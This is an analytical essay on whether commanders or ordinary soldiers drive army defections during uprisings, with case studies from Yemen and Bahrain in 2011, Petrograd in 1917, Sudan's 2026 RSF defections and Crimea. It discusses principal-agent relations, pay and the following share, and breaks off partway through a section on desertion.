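# Do commanders or rank-and-file soldiers decide whether an army defects during an uprising?

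## Ranks, orders and the ways soldiers stop obeying

In March 2011, during the Arab Spring, a Yemeni general declared his support for protesters demanding that President Ali Abdullah Saleh resign, and the armoured division he commanded defected with him. In Syria, where an uprising against President Bashar al-Assad began the same month, soldiers slipped away from the army alone or in small groups, while most of their commanders stayed loyal.

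The success of a mass uprising often depends on whether the army obeys the ruler's orders to suppress it. That decision may lie with the commanders, who may be able to lead whole units to defect, or with the ordinary soldiers, who hold the rifles. Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, complained that existing accounts of relations between armies and governments often ignored the effects of hierarchy, and they used Yemen, Syria and Bahrain to show why rank matters. Who decides also affects what a ruler would gain by replacing soldiers with machines. Doing so would remove any check that soldiers have on the ruler, but might leave any that commanders have.

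### The chain of command

An army consists of units inside larger units, each led by one person. The ruler gives orders to a few senior commanders, such as the chief of staff and the generals who lead corps and divisions. Below them are the commanders of brigades, battalions and companies, then the junior officers who lead platoons, then the sergeants, then the soldiers. The unit sizes below are American and come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The United States Institute of Peace's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations* lists the senior sergeant who works beside each officer.

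| Unit | Who leads it | Senior sergeant beside the officer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squad | Sergeant | none | 4–12 |
| Platoon | Lieutenant | Platoon sergeant | 16–50 |
| Company | Captain | First sergeant | 60–200 |
| Battalion | Lieutenant colonel | Sergeant major | 400–1,000 |
| Brigade | Colonel | Sergeant major | 4,000–4,700 |
| Division | Major general | Sergeant major | 12,000–16,000 |
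| Corps | Lieutenant general | Sergeant major | 40,000–100,000 |

Other armies have used much the same hierarchy, but with units of different sizes. One company that rebelled in Petrograd, the Russian capital, in 1917 had 350 men, and another had 1,000.

A commander is an officer with authority over a whole unit, from a company to a division. Many officers are not commanders in this sense, such as staff officers and lieutenants who lead platoons under a captain. The rank and file are the soldiers and police who command no unit, whether they are conscripts or professionals. Sergeants fall between the two groups. They come from the ranks and spend their days with the soldiers, but the officers' orders usually reach the soldiers through them. In the American chain of command, a division general's order to clear a city square is passed down six times to reach a private, the last time by a sergeant.

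### Two links that can break

In what economists call a principal-agent relation, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose effort and loyalty it cannot fully see, as a homeowner relies on a builder. Albrecht and Ohl apply the idea to armies facing unrest, where the relation occurs at least twice, between the ruler and his commanders and between each commander and his soldiers.

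A ruler needs officers to suppress an uprising, and most of what he knows about their performance comes from the officers themselves. In February 1917 Tsar Nicholas II was at military headquarters in Mogilev, far from the capital. *The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R.*, an official Soviet account, quotes a letter in which he told his wife that the disorder among the troops came from a convalescent company, "according to news I got", and wondered why the commander of the Guards was not controlling the men. Taylor's *The Army and the Revolution, 1917* reports that by 1 March more than 170,000 of the 180,000 soldiers in the capital's garrison had joined the insurrection.

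A commander is the ruler's agent but also his soldiers' principal, so he has the same difficulty monitoring them that the ruler has monitoring him. A captain can stand behind a platoon and see whether it fires, but he will struggle to tell whether the men are aiming high to miss, and he cannot stand behind every platoon at once. A general who is willing to carry out the ruler's orders may therefore be unable to, because his soldiers won't obey him.

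Rulers who fear a coup tend to focus on their relationship with commanders. They rotate top officers, promote relatives or members of their own ethnic group, and discourage joint exercises. They also split the forces into rival bodies that can fight each other if one rebels, which scholars call counterbalancing. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, reviews research suggesting that these precautions frustrate the troops and make them harder to monitor. If that is right, some of the measures that protect a ruler from his generals also make his soldiers more likely to abandon him in an uprising.

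### What people do with an order to repress

Soldiers and officers who are ordered to fire on a crowd may obey, and many do. They may also shirk, which means appearing to comply while doing less than the order requires, such as by arriving late, shooting over people's heads, or asking for the instructions again in writing. Senior officers can shirk more diplomatically. In *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups*, Brooks and Pion-Berlin (2022) describe how Chilean military leaders, during the mass protests of 2019, established in advance what they would and would not do by "clarifying" presidential statements that implied an order to repress.

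Staying in barracks goes a step further, because the unit does not deploy at all. Albrecht and Ohl classify both this and going into exile as "exit". In both cases the ruler loses the force without his opponents gaining it.

Desertion means leaving the force without joining its opponents. A soldier can desert alone, whereas a mutiny is a collective refusal of orders by soldiers who stay together, usually against their own superiors. Mutineers normally want something from the army and mean to remain in it. In January 2017 soldiers in Côte d'Ivoire seized the country's second city, Bouaké, to demand bonuses and better living conditions, and the revolt spread to at least eight other cities. Further mutinies followed that year, and they stopped only when the government promised some 8,500 soldiers the equivalent of $19,000 each. *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018* (Schiel, Powell and Faulkner 2022),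 the source for this case, counts 159 mutinies on the continent, nine of them with lower confidence. It uses a narrower definition, which requires that the soldiers' main goal at the outset be something other than political power, and it leaves out the police.

Defection means leaving the ruler's side and actively supporting the opposition. Dworschak describes it as a mixture of desertion and mutiny, since defectors leave the state's army and openly rebel against it. He notes that some scholars use "defection" to mean simply desertion. Databases also use the terms inconsistently. Schiel and colleagues found one that listed an April 1997 episode in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo as a mutiny, although the soldiers, from the 21st brigade, had left their army and sided with the rebels.

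In a coup, part of the military or the governing elite tries to seize power for itself. Dworschak distinguishes this from defection because coup plotters need much more coordination and strike at the centre of government, while a defection can happen in a provincial garrison and involve only one person. Defectors also need an opposition to join, which plotters do not. Plotters generally want to keep the army intact and keep their own ranks in it.

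These labels matter because researchers use them to count defections, and they can classify the same army in opposite ways. In 2011, Tunisia's army agreed to guard infrastructure and carry out its constitutional tasks, but did no more for President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. Brooks and Pion-Berlin find no sign that he expressly ordered it to shoot and that it openly refused. Some scholars therefore classed the army as loyal, while Dworschak names it as a prime example of defection. Brooks and Pion-Berlin think, with good reason, that "loyal" is a mistake, because the army resisted being drawn into the repression and then used its influence to keep Ben Ali's regime from returning. But its earlier conduct looks more like shirking than side-switching. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) attribute part of the mixed evidence in this field to measures that lump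 such behaviour together. They separate shirking, vocal support for the opposition, withdrawal of support, desertion and side-switching.

A single episode can also go from mutiny or defection to a coup within days. On Saturday 11 October 2025, soldiers from CAPSAT, an elite unit in Madagascar, left their barracks and joined protesters marching against President Andry Rajoelina. The German broadcaster DW reported that the unit also chose a new head of the army. On the following Tuesday its leader, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, stood in uniform outside the presidential palace and told a news agency that the army had "taken power", according to The Standard's *The Madagascar colonel who sent the president fleeing and took power* (2025).

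### Who starts, and who leaves with whom

Yemen and Syria differ in who started the break and in whether people left as a group or one by one. These differences are separate, since either commanders or rank-and-file soldiers can start either kind of departure.

| | The unit goes together | People go singly |
|---|---|---|
| **A commander starts it** | He changes sides and most of his unit comes along (Yemen, 2011) | He crosses or flees alone, and his soldiers then choose for themselves |
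| **The rank and file start it** | Soldiers and sergeants break with their officers and cross as a body, or press their commander into coming (Petrograd, 1917) | Soldiers leave from many units while most commanders stay (Syria, 2011–12) |

Unit defection occurs when a commander and most of the unit change sides together. Individual defection occurs when people leave singly from many units and most commanders stay. Either the commander or the soldiers may initiate a unit defection, so the term covers both a colonel who leads his men across and one who chooses to join men who would have gone without him.

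The Volhynia Regiment shows that a mutiny can begin among sergeants and privates. On 26 February 1917, by the calendar Russia then used, the regiment's training company for sergeants fired on demonstrators in Petrograd. One of the soldiers described what followed in a memoir that the Soviet history quotes at length. That evening Sergeant Timofey Kirpichnikov read out the commander's order to form up again at seven the next morning. Eighteen men, a mix of privates and squad and platoon leaders who had risen from the ranks, met in the barracks and agreed that the company would form up at six instead, without the officers. Kirpichnikov spoke to the 350 men, who hardly needed persuading, and they resolved not to fire on the crowds. When the commander, Vice-Captain Lashkevich, greeted them in the morning, they shouted "Hurrah!" instead of the regulation reply. A sergeant told him that the cheer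 was the signal to stop obeying him. Lashkevich tried to read them a telegram from the tsar, then gave up and ran. Two men shot at him from a window as he crossed the yard, and he fell at the gate. The other officers left with the regimental cash chest and standard.

The company then sent delegates to its neighbours. A company of 1,000 soldiers evacuated from the front joined first. The men then went to the barracks of the Preobrazhensky and Lithuania regiments, which also joined. A parliamentary commission counted 600 insurgent soldiers on the afternoon of 26 February and 66,700 on the evening of the 27th, according to a tally reprinted in the Soviet history. Taylor gives a similar figure for the 27th, more than 65,000.

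The book is partisan and credits the Bolshevik Party with creating the conditions for the mutiny, but the soldier it quotes does not mention the party when he describes what happened. His account also differs from the book's narration, in which the soldiers kill a junior officer as well as the commander. The central claim that sergeants and privates planned the mutiny without their officers is easier to trust, because it fits Taylor's description of the "vast gulf" between officers and troops in that army. Yet anyone who saw only whole companies marching through the city with their weapons might have thought their commanders were responsible.

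A coup led by officers can also be mistaken for a revolt from below. In 1992 soldiers in Sierra Leone abandoned the front line of a civil war and set out for the capital, Freetown, apparently in protest over their hardships. The mutiny ended in a coup. Schiel and colleagues report interviews by the researcher Maggie Dwyer in which the enlisted men insisted that they had gone to mutiny and had not thought of taking power, while the officers described the mutiny as a ruse to get the men to come.

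Madagascar fits the table less neatly. Soldiers in Randrianirina's own unit listened to him, but he also appealed directly to soldiers under other commanders. "Do not accept orders from your superiors to shoot at your friends," he told them, in a speech that Africanews' *Madagascar* (2025) reported, and he asked them to wait for his unit's instructions. Soldiers in other units who took that advice would have been disobeying their own commanders at the request of a commander from another unit.

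### Three meanings of "decide"

When people say that soldiers or commanders "decided", they may mean only that this group moved first, as the eighteen men in the corner did in the Volhynia Regiment.

It may mean that they brought others with them. Kirpichnikov did this with his company, and the officers in Sierra Leone did it by misleading their men about the purpose of the journey. Those who bring others with them need not be the first to mutiny. For example, a popular commander may join on the second day and bring in three battalions that would otherwise have stayed out.

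In the most demanding sense, a person or group decides the outcome only if a different choice by them would have changed it. The first person to act may not meet this standard. If the company next door would have mutinied an hour later anyway, Kirpichnikov's courage changed little except the timing. A general who acts last can still decide the outcome if his division is the only one left that would shoot.

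This meaning is also the hardest to find evidence for, because it concerns something that did not happen. On 27 and 28 February the Russian high command was still trying to crush the rising. General Mikhail Alekseev, the chief of staff, ordered several divisions from the front to join an expedition under General Nikolai Ivanov. By 2 March Alekseev had polled the front commanders, and all of them favoured the tsar's abdication. Taylor describes the generals as largely reacting to events in the capital, which suggests that the garrison had settled the matter before the generals gave their opinion. But the generals had not yet tested whether troops from the front would put down the rising. According to the Soviet history, Ivanov's soldiers fraternised with the revolutionaries almost as soon as they arrived, though Soviet historians had good reason to tell it that way. Taylor notes that the tsar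 himself telegraphed Ivanov at midnight on 1 March to halt, before the reinforcements had reached him, so nobody found out whether those divisions would have fought.

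## How a commander changes sides and takes a unit along

In Yemen in 2011, a general changed sides first and his soldiers followed, whereas in Petrograd the garrison had changed sides before most of the generals gave an opinion. A commander can take his unit with him only if his soldiers keep obeying him after he stops obeying his own superior, and they do not always do so.

### Three armies in one year

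*Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* is based on 114 interviews with soldiers and other witnesses from Bahrain, Yemen and Syria. All three countries had uprisings in 2011, and all three rulers had long used patronage to tie officers to themselves. Those similarities cannot explain why Bahrain's army held together, Yemen's split and Syria's lost people mainly from its lower ranks. Albrecht and Ohl looked for the explanation in what each rank stood to gain and how free it was to act.

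They built the theory from these three armies, so its fit with them is weak evidence, and only other cases can show how far it holds. Interviews after the event can also mislead, because men who followed their general have reasons to remember acting from conviction, while those who stayed have reasons to say they had no choice.

In their account, commanders are loyal when an uprising begins. They defect only once they expect the ruler to be out of office soon and have a way to coordinate with one another that he does not control.

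### Betting against the ruler

A senior commander already has a good position, and he will probably keep it if the ruler survives. In *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders*, in The Washington Post, Albrecht summarised the research and described the commander's choice as one between limited but certain rewards and a gamble on larger ones. Early in an uprising nobody knows how it will end, so most commanders take the certain reward.

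Albrecht and Ohl argue this in words, but a line of arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the commander's estimate of the chance that the ruler falls. If the ruler survives, a commander who stayed gets *L*, and one who defected gets *P*, which may be a firing squad. If the ruler falls, a commander who defected gets *R* from the successor, and one who stayed gets *B*. Defecting is the better bet when

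*p* × (*R* − *B*) > (1 − *p*) × (*L* − *P*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 10, *P* is −40, *R* is 15 and *B* is 0. The commander should then defect only if he thinks the ruler has at least a 77 per cent chance of falling. If the successor offers 50 instead of 15, the threshold drops to 50 per cent. If the ruler is about to arrest him anyway, *L* is no better than *P*, so he gains by defecting even when the ruler looks fairly secure. A ruler who moves against a suspect general can therefore cause the defection he was trying to prevent.

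The formula treats *p* as fixed, although a commander who leaves makes the ruler more likely to fall, especially if he takes many soldiers with him. The number he brings also affects how much a successor will reward him and how easily the ruler can catch him.

The opposition can influence *R* and *B*. The political scientist Julien Morency-Laflamme compared the uprisings in Benin (1989–90) and Togo (1990–93) and found that an alliance between officers and the opposition depended partly on promises that acknowledged the officers' interests. In Togo, a national conference called for the forced retirement of many senior officers and the arrest of some who were close to President Gnassingbé Eyadéma. This gave officers little to hope for from a new government, and the army kept Eyadéma in power. Morency-Laflamme cites an estimate that 90 per cent of military personnel in Benin stopped supporting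 President Mathieu Kérékou during the crisis. The two armies also differed in composition. He argues that filling a force with loyalists creates a core of people with a strong stake in the regime, whereas splitting it into rival bodies leaves some of those bodies free to ally with the opposition.

### From private talks to a public break

A commander who defects alone is easy to crush, so he wants to know who would join him or at least stand aside. Asking is dangerous because a colleague may report him. Rulers increase the danger by rotating officers and setting rival security services to watch them. Officers who come from the same village or tribe, or who fought together for years, have reasons to meet besides plotting and some reason to trust each other.

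Then the commander announces his decision. For other commanders who were waiting to see whether he was serious, the announcement is evidence that he is, because he cannot easily take it back. It also gives his soldiers a choice most of them did not expect.

Once a commander announces that the unit has changed sides, a soldier no longer has to leave the barracks to join the opposition. He can stay out of trouble by reporting for duty as usual, which now means serving the opposition, and he would have to leave to stay with the ruler. He has the same sergeant, and his orders may be as ordinary as guarding a street. Many soldiers with no strong view will probably do what the people around them are doing, under the officer they already obey.

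Pay can keep soldiers with a commander who has changed sides. If they receive their wages in cash through him, he can keep paying them as long as he has money, and anyone who returns to the ruler has to find another paymaster. If the treasury pays each soldier directly, the ruler can stop the whole unit's wages and offer them again to those who come back.

A commander also controls much of what his soldiers hear. Those confined to barracks may depend on their officers to learn who is winning, although phones have made soldiers less dependent than they were in 1992, when officers in Sierra Leone misled their men. He can also punish soldiers who try to go back to the ruler, or stop them with the same guards and military police who would have kept them from joining the crowd.

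Albrecht and Ohl find that soldiers are most likely to carry out orders when their commanders have this kind of leverage over them. The leverage works whether the order is to shoot at protesters or to protect them. It worked for a rebellious general in Yemen and for the king in Bahrain.

### Yemen, 2011

Ali Abdullah Saleh became president of North Yemen in 1978, after assassins had killed two presidents. He and his fellow tribesmen from the Sanhan clan informally agreed that if he too was killed, Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar, who came from the same village, would succeed him. A retired officer described this pact to the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, for its report *Yemen's Military-Security Reform* (2013). The officer also said that Saleh gave commands to relatives and clansmen "so that he could sleep at night without fear".

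Mohsen commanded the north-western military region and the First Armoured Division. In the 2000s he ceased to be the heir because Saleh began preparing his own son, Ahmed Ali, for the presidency. The Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies in Doha described the rivalry in *The Army and Popular Revolution in Yemen* (2011), published less than a month after the army split. Ahmed Ali commanded the Republican Guard, an elite force that became the main recipient of American military aid, which grew from $5 million in 2006 to $155 million in 2010. Saleh removed officers close to Mohsen and created a new armoured division to rival his. Meanwhile, a series of wars against Houthi rebels in the northern province of Sa'ada exhausted Mohsen's division. According to leaked American cables, Yemeni authorities gave the Saudi air force misleading intelligence that nearly led it to bomb a base where Mohsen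 was.

So Mohsen had less and less to expect from Saleh, but he still did not join the protests when they began in early February 2011. On 2 February Saleh promised to leave at the end of his term and not to hand power to his son, but the protests kept growing. On 18 March a massacre of demonstrators at Change Square in Sanaa, the capital, killed more than fifty people. Two or three days later (ACRPS gives 20 March and Crisis Group 21 March), Mohsen declared his support for the uprising and promised to protect the protesters.

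Other commanders declared support for the uprising at about the same time. ACRPS names the heads of the eastern and central military regions, one of them a cousin of the president, and General Hamid al-Qushaibi, who led the 310th Brigade north of Sanaa. The commander of an air base in Hodeidah province became the first air force officer to join. The close timing across distant commands suggests that some of them had talked beforehand, though the massacre might have prompted each separately. Florence Gaub argued in *Whatever happened to Yemen's army?* (2015) that Mohsen's move triggered the defection of other senior officers and of whole units.

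Soldiers changed sides too, mostly by brigade. Critical Threats Project's *2012 Yemen Order of Battle* (2012), a list of units compiled by researchers in Washington, puts an asterisk next to the units and commanders that announced support for the uprising during 2011. It marks Mohsen's division as a whole and, separately, 22 brigades. Four of these brigades were in the Republican Guard, even though the president's son commanded it, and sixteen were in the air force, which another close relative of the president commanded. If the list is right, the head of a service did not control what its brigades did.

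Money is one likely reason soldiers followed their commanders. Brigade commanders handed out their soldiers' salaries, according to the Critical Threats Project, so a soldier's livelihood depended on an officer a few levels above him rather than on the head of the air force or the president. Albrecht and Ohl likewise attribute the loyalty of Mohsen's own troops mainly to the pay he supplied. They add that soldiers who followed him had to do little fighting against fellow tribesmen. Crisis Group described an army whose soldiers were loyal to individual commanders, and in 2013 it recommended that the new government pay all soldiers and police directly. This would have removed one of a general's main means of bringing his men into politics.

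The asterisks do not show who started each brigade's change of sides. Most of the air force brigades have an asterisk beside the unit but not beside the commander. Airmen may have acted without their commander, or a new commander may have taken over by the time the project published the list in April 2012. The list also sometimes differs from ACRPS's account, which reported in April 2011 that the Republican Guard's 61st and 62nd Brigades had defected. The list has no asterisk for either brigade, or for al-Qushaibi or his brigade.

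It is also hard to know how many soldiers would have followed Mohsen without being paid to, because they would have acted the same way whether they were moved by his control over their pay or by sympathy for the protesters. His troops were in or near a city where many demonstrators had just died, and he first asked them to stand between the crowd and its attackers, which some may have been glad to do.

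The defections did not defeat Saleh's forces. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) judged Mohsen's division weaker than the Republican Guard in the quantity and quality of its firepower, though he could also draw on his network among Yemen's Islamists. The resulting stalemate ended with an agreement, brokered by the neighbouring Gulf states, under which Saleh gave up power in return for immunity in Yemen. Mohsen had changed the bargaining by making it much harder to clear the squares by force.

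Saleh had appointed relatives to prevent such defections. Knights (2013), in *The Military Role in Yemen's Protests*, argued that the policy increased the danger, because the parts of the army outside the family's control saw the uprising as a chance to become a power base of their own after Saleh. Mohsen, one of the clansmen Saleh had promoted, turned against him when a closer relative took Mohsen's place in the succession.

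### Bahrain, 2011

In 2011, King Hamad bin Isa al-Khalifa of Bahrain ordered his forces to contain and then clear the protest sites, and nearly all of them obeyed. Albrecht explains this with the same two relationships he uses to explain Yemen. Members of the ruling family held the senior commands and would have lost them if the regime had reformed. They could also watch their soldiers closely and punish disobedience, which is easier in a small country, so soldiers had little room to act on any sympathy for the protesters.

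Albrecht and Ohl's first condition was also missing. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to Bahrain in mid-March, and an officer judging whether the king would last had to take those forces into account.

Many observers offer a simpler explanation, that Sunni soldiers were facing a mainly Shiite crowd. Albrecht accepts that sectarian feeling may have affected soldiers' attitudes, but he thinks hierarchy explains more. Bahrain alone cannot settle this, because commanders with a stake in the monarchy, closely watched soldiers and a sectarian divide would all lead to obedience, and there were too few defectors to compare with those who stayed. The case does show that a strong hold over soldiers need not make an army more likely to split. Such a hold lets commanders take their units with them if they defect, but Bahrain's commanders did not want to defect.

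### Sudan, 2026

Commanders have led a long run of defections in Sudan in 2026, but in a civil war rather than an uprising. Since April 2023 the army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group under General Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo. A commander who leaves the RSF joins another armed force that can feed and defend his men, which protesters cannot do. These cases therefore help explain how commanders bring fighters along, but they are much less useful for explaining when an army will abandon a ruler.

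The RSF itself had to choose sides during the 2018–19 uprising, when President Omar al-Bashir ordered it into Khartoum to suppress the protests. According to The National (2026), it stayed neutral and later supported the generals who removed him.

The best-documented of the recent defectors is Major General Al-Nour Ahmed Adam, known as al-Qubba, a founding member of the RSF. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's Burhan receives defecting RSF Commander Qubba in Northern State* (2026) traces his break to the RSF's capture of El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, in October 2025. He had been a key commander in the battles for the city and expected to become the state's military governor, but the post went to a relative of Dagalo. Darfur24, a Sudanese news outlet, gave a similar account but named the post as command of the 6th Division. In both accounts, his grievance was much like Mohsen's.

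Al-Qubba had trouble keeping his plans from his superiors. RSF sources told Sudan Tribune (*RSF defections erode combat core*, 2026) that the leadership had intercepted his communications with a senior security official and a member of Sudan's ruling council, questioned him, and put him under surveillance. But the RSF did not control his clan. ACLED, which tracks armed conflicts, reports in *How is RSF infighting reshaping the war in Sudan?* that the army negotiated through Musa Hilal, an old rival of Dagalo who had once commanded al-Qubba and came from the same branch of the Rizeigat tribe.

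Al-Qubba left on 9 April 2026, just ahead of an RSF unit coming to arrest him. His convoy drove across the desert towards northern Sudan, and army drones struck the RSF fighters waiting along the route. Ten days later Burhan received him in the town of Dongola and reportedly gave him his own car. An RSF tribunal sentenced al-Qubba to death in his absence, and RSF units allegedly raided and looted the homes of his clan around Kutum, the area he had left. Anyone deciding whether to follow him had to consider the relatives who would have to stay behind.

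Burhan offered an amnesty to RSF fighters in the first days of the war and renewed it in February 2026. Magdy (2026), in *A top paramilitary commander defects to Sudan's military*, quoted him as saying that "doors are open" to those who lay down their arms. Human Rights Watch could not verify that the army had formally granted the amnesty to the best-known defectors, but it quoted the director of a Darfur victims' organisation who had seen defectors moving freely around the capital (*Sudan: Hold Defecting Armed Group Commanders to Account*, allAfrica, 2026). Money may also have helped. The National's sources described financial incentives and long-planned operations by army intelligence, and David Njaaga's *Saudi Arabia paid RSF commanders to defect, report says* relayed a claim by the newsletter Africa Intelligence that Saudi Arabia had paid two commanders millions of dollars.

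Al-Qubba kept his force after he crossed. By 1 May it was deploying south of Khartoum and Omdurman, according to Sudan Tribune's *RSF defector's forces deployed in Khartoum and Omdurman* (2026). RFI's *Guerre au Soudan* (2026) reported that he later helped Musa Khamiseen, another RSF general from North Darfur, prepare his departure in August. Sudan Tribune's *Fresh RSF defection to Sudanese army sparks outrage over Darfur war crimes* (2026) described him welcoming the new arrivals in Omdurman. Would-be defectors inside the RSF now knew someone on the other side who had survived the journey.

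Anadolu's *Sudan's Army Reports Mass Defections From Rival RSF* (2026) mentions another group that had crossed the week before Khamiseen's. At the end of August, the RSF's intelligence chief in North Kordofan, Abubakr Hamouda Dahloub, brought over another group, according to state media cited by Sudan Tribune (2026). By late November, senior commanders were changing sides almost weekly and bringing hundreds of fighters, according to ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026).

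The counts for al-Qubba vary widely, and the highest is from ADF Magazine (2026), which the United States Africa Command publishes. The counts for Khamiseen's group agree closely, but largely because they come from the Sudanese army, which benefits from reporting large numbers. Africanews (2026) attributes its figures to the Sudanese authorities.

| Leader and date | Who gave the figure | People | Vehicles |
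|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qubba, April 2026 | Sources of Darfur24 | not given | about 21 |
| Al-Qubba | A government official, in Darfur24 | not given | closer to 100 |
| Al-Qubba | Sudan Tribune | not given | 46 |
| Al-Qubba | ADF Magazine | "a group of loyalists" | more than 130 |
| Al-Qubba | Local media, cited by Magdy | dozens | not given |
| Leader not named, August 2026 | Anadolu | 300, including 21 commanders | not given |
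| Khamiseen, August 2026 | Sudanese authorities, in Africanews | 318, including 4 commanders | up to 50 |
| Khamiseen | RFI | more than 315 | about 50 |
| Dahloub, August 2026 | State media, in Sudan Tribune | about 200 | not given |

"Commander" must have a loose meaning in some of these reports. A group of 300 people with 21 commanders has one for every fourteen people, so most of those commanders could not have led a company.

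The figures don't show what fraction of a commander's force came with him, because the reports don't say how many he led before. Sudan Tribune described al-Qubba as the RSF's third-ranking field commander. If that is accurate, a few dozen vehicles were a small part of what he had directed at El Fasher, and the people in them were probably those tied to him personally. Abu Aqla Keikal, who in October 2024 became the first senior commander to leave, also seems to have brought only part of his force. The Jerusalem Post reported that he came with "some of his troops". Keikal led his own armed group, the Sudan Shield Forces, which he had taken into the RSF only the year before.

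Al-Qubba has suggested that far more fighters would leave if they could. *Sudan: Al-Noor Al-Goba* (2026), a state news agency report carried by allAfrica, says he told a seminar in September 2026 that 70 per cent of the RSF's members supported the army but feared execution or torture. The agency had helped to organise the seminar, and he had a clear motive to make the claim. But if even part of it is true, some fighters who follow a commander have already decided to leave, and they go with him because he has vehicles and a safe route, not because of his influence over them.

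The RSF has survived these losses so far. Africa Confidential's *Defections test the family running the RSF* (2026) judged in November that the disputes behind them were straining the organisation, but that it could still wage war.

### Commanders whom few people followed

Rear Admiral Denis Berezovsky became head of Ukraine's navy on 1 March 2014, while Russian troops were taking control of Crimea, where the navy had its headquarters. The next day he swore allegiance to Crimea's new pro-Russian authorities. The government in Kyiv dismissed him, opened a treason case and appointed Rear Admiral Serhiy Haiduk in his place.

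On 3 March both men spoke to the officers at headquarters in Sevastopol. According to press accounts of the meeting, Berezovsky promised that anyone who joined him would keep his rank and pay. Haiduk read out the order that had removed Berezovsky as navy chief. The officers applauded Haiduk, and the navy did not follow Berezovsky.

Berezovsky had held the highest post in the service for only one day. He had no record of paying these officers, and they had only his word that the new authorities would. Kyiv could still reach them and had named a replacement within hours, so refusing him would not leave them without a commander. He was also asking them to join the side whose soldiers had surrounded their bases. Mohsen, by contrast, had led his division for decades, paid its soldiers and asked them to protect people in their own capital.

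The case differs from an uprising in one important way: the opponent was a foreign army. Russia annexed Crimea later that month and seized the remaining Ukrainian bases. Most of the Ukrainian service members on the peninsula then stayed rather than leave for the mainland, and many entered Russian service. Almost none of them had responded to an admiral's appeal on 3 March, but thousands changed sides within weeks because Russia controlled the place where they lived and where many had families.

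A general may also have no unit to bring. In February 2019 Francisco Yánez, an air force general in charge of strategic planning, recorded a video recognising Juan Guaidó, the opposition leader who claimed Venezuela's presidency. Yánez said that 90 per cent of the armed forces no longer supported President Nicolás Maduro, but the armed forces stayed with Maduro. Yánez was senior but not a commander in the sense used here, and his claim about what soldiers privately wanted did not help them act on it. His claim is also a reason for caution about al-Qubba's figure of 70 per cent.

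Other commanders have a unit but defect without it. Manaf Tlass, a Republican Guard general from a family close to the Assads, fled Syria in 2012 without his brigade. In Sudan, Brigadier General Ali Rizqallah, known as Savannah, announced his break with the RSF on 11 May 2026 without disclosing where he would go next. Sudan Tribune's *Dissident RSF commander Savannah arrives in Khartoum* (2026) reported that he reached Khartoum from Port Sudan four days later. He had reportedly travelled through South Sudan, India and Saudi Arabia, a route an armed unit could not have taken, so any of his fighters who changed sides had to travel separately.

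Yemen's split may have included similar cases. The Critical Threats Project marks Ali Shabibi, commander of the Republican Guard's 26th Brigade, as having declared for the uprising, but not his brigade. It also marks only the commanders of the 127th Brigade and of an air defence brigade in the north-west. The soldiers may not have followed their commanders, or the project may have found statements by the officers but no reports about their men.

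### The following share

A commander's following share is the fraction of his unit that changes sides with him. If a colonel leads 1,500 people and 1,200 go with him, his following share is 80 per cent. Berezovsky's was close to zero. Mohsen's must have been high, since his division kept operating under him, but no source gives a figure.

The cases suggest that whether a commander can take a unit along depends heavily on who pays the soldiers and how quickly the ruler can replace him. A commander needs years to fill a unit with people who owe him their jobs or come from his clan. When rulers rotate officers frequently, commanders have less time to do this.

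The share of soldiers who follow a commander also depends on what he asks them to do. Soldiers are more likely to agree to guard a crowd than to attack the regiment across the city, so the share could fall sharply between the first order and the second. A unit that follows its commander into the opposition will not necessarily fight for it. The share can also grow later, as in Crimea, where people who refused on the day went over once the other side had won.

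A single percentage for how many troops follow a defecting commander would be misleading, whether for one general or for a whole army. The same general might bring nine-tenths of a brigade he built himself but only a tenth of a larger force that his superiors assigned him for one campaign. This may be roughly what happened with al-Qubba.

The share is hard to measure because it requires knowing how many people were in the unit to begin with. Yemeni brigade commanders often exaggerated the size of their brigades, since they received the money for salaries. If a brigade has 1,500 soldiers on its payroll but only 1,000 in its barracks, and 900 of them follow the commander, the true share is 90 per cent, but the payroll figure would give 60 per cent. Published figures for Yemen also conflict. The Critical Threats Project estimated a typical brigade at about 1,500 troops, which would put 24,000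 people in the sixteen air force brigades it marked as supporting the uprising, while ACRPS put the entire air force at 5,000.

It is also hard to generalize from the commanders who did defect. An officer who doubts that his men would follow him has a strong reason to stay loyal, or to go abroad quietly as Tlass did. Those who announce a break in front of their troops mostly expect to be obeyed. The share of their men who follow them is therefore likely to be higher than an average commander in the same army could have achieved, and the ruler's other generals may know that fewer of their own men would follow them.

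## How soldiers desert or mutiny without their commanders

When a commander changes sides, his soldiers can join the opposition by staying in their unit. If he stays loyal, a soldier who no longer wants to fight for the ruler has to desert or find enough comrades to mutiny. Most of those who act desert, alone or with a few friends. Syria's army lost more than half its personnel to desertion and casualties between 2011 and 2014, but it did not split.

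### What a soldier needs in order to leave

The rank and file often have more reasons to leave than their generals do. They do the shooting and come under fire. Albrecht wrote in The Washington Post that for many of them, the army is mainly a job with little chance of promotion. Some fear for their lives, some refuse to kill civilians, and some have friends or relatives in the crowd.

Soldiers often shoot at protesters even when they have something in common with them. Ohl's dissertation, *The Soldier's Dilemma*, compares how soldiers behaved in Jordan in 1970, Iraq in 1991, Bahrain in 2011 and Syria from 2011 to 2014. In Jordan, and in the early stages of the Syrian uprising, soldiers often used lethal force against people of their own ethnic group. Ohl argues that soldiers are more willing to shoot if they think foreigners are backing the uprising or the protesters' methods are illegitimate.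 Soldiers who believe neither may still shoot if their orders are clear, someone is watching them, and disobedience is regularly punished. An army can therefore hold together even if many of its soldiers would like to leave.

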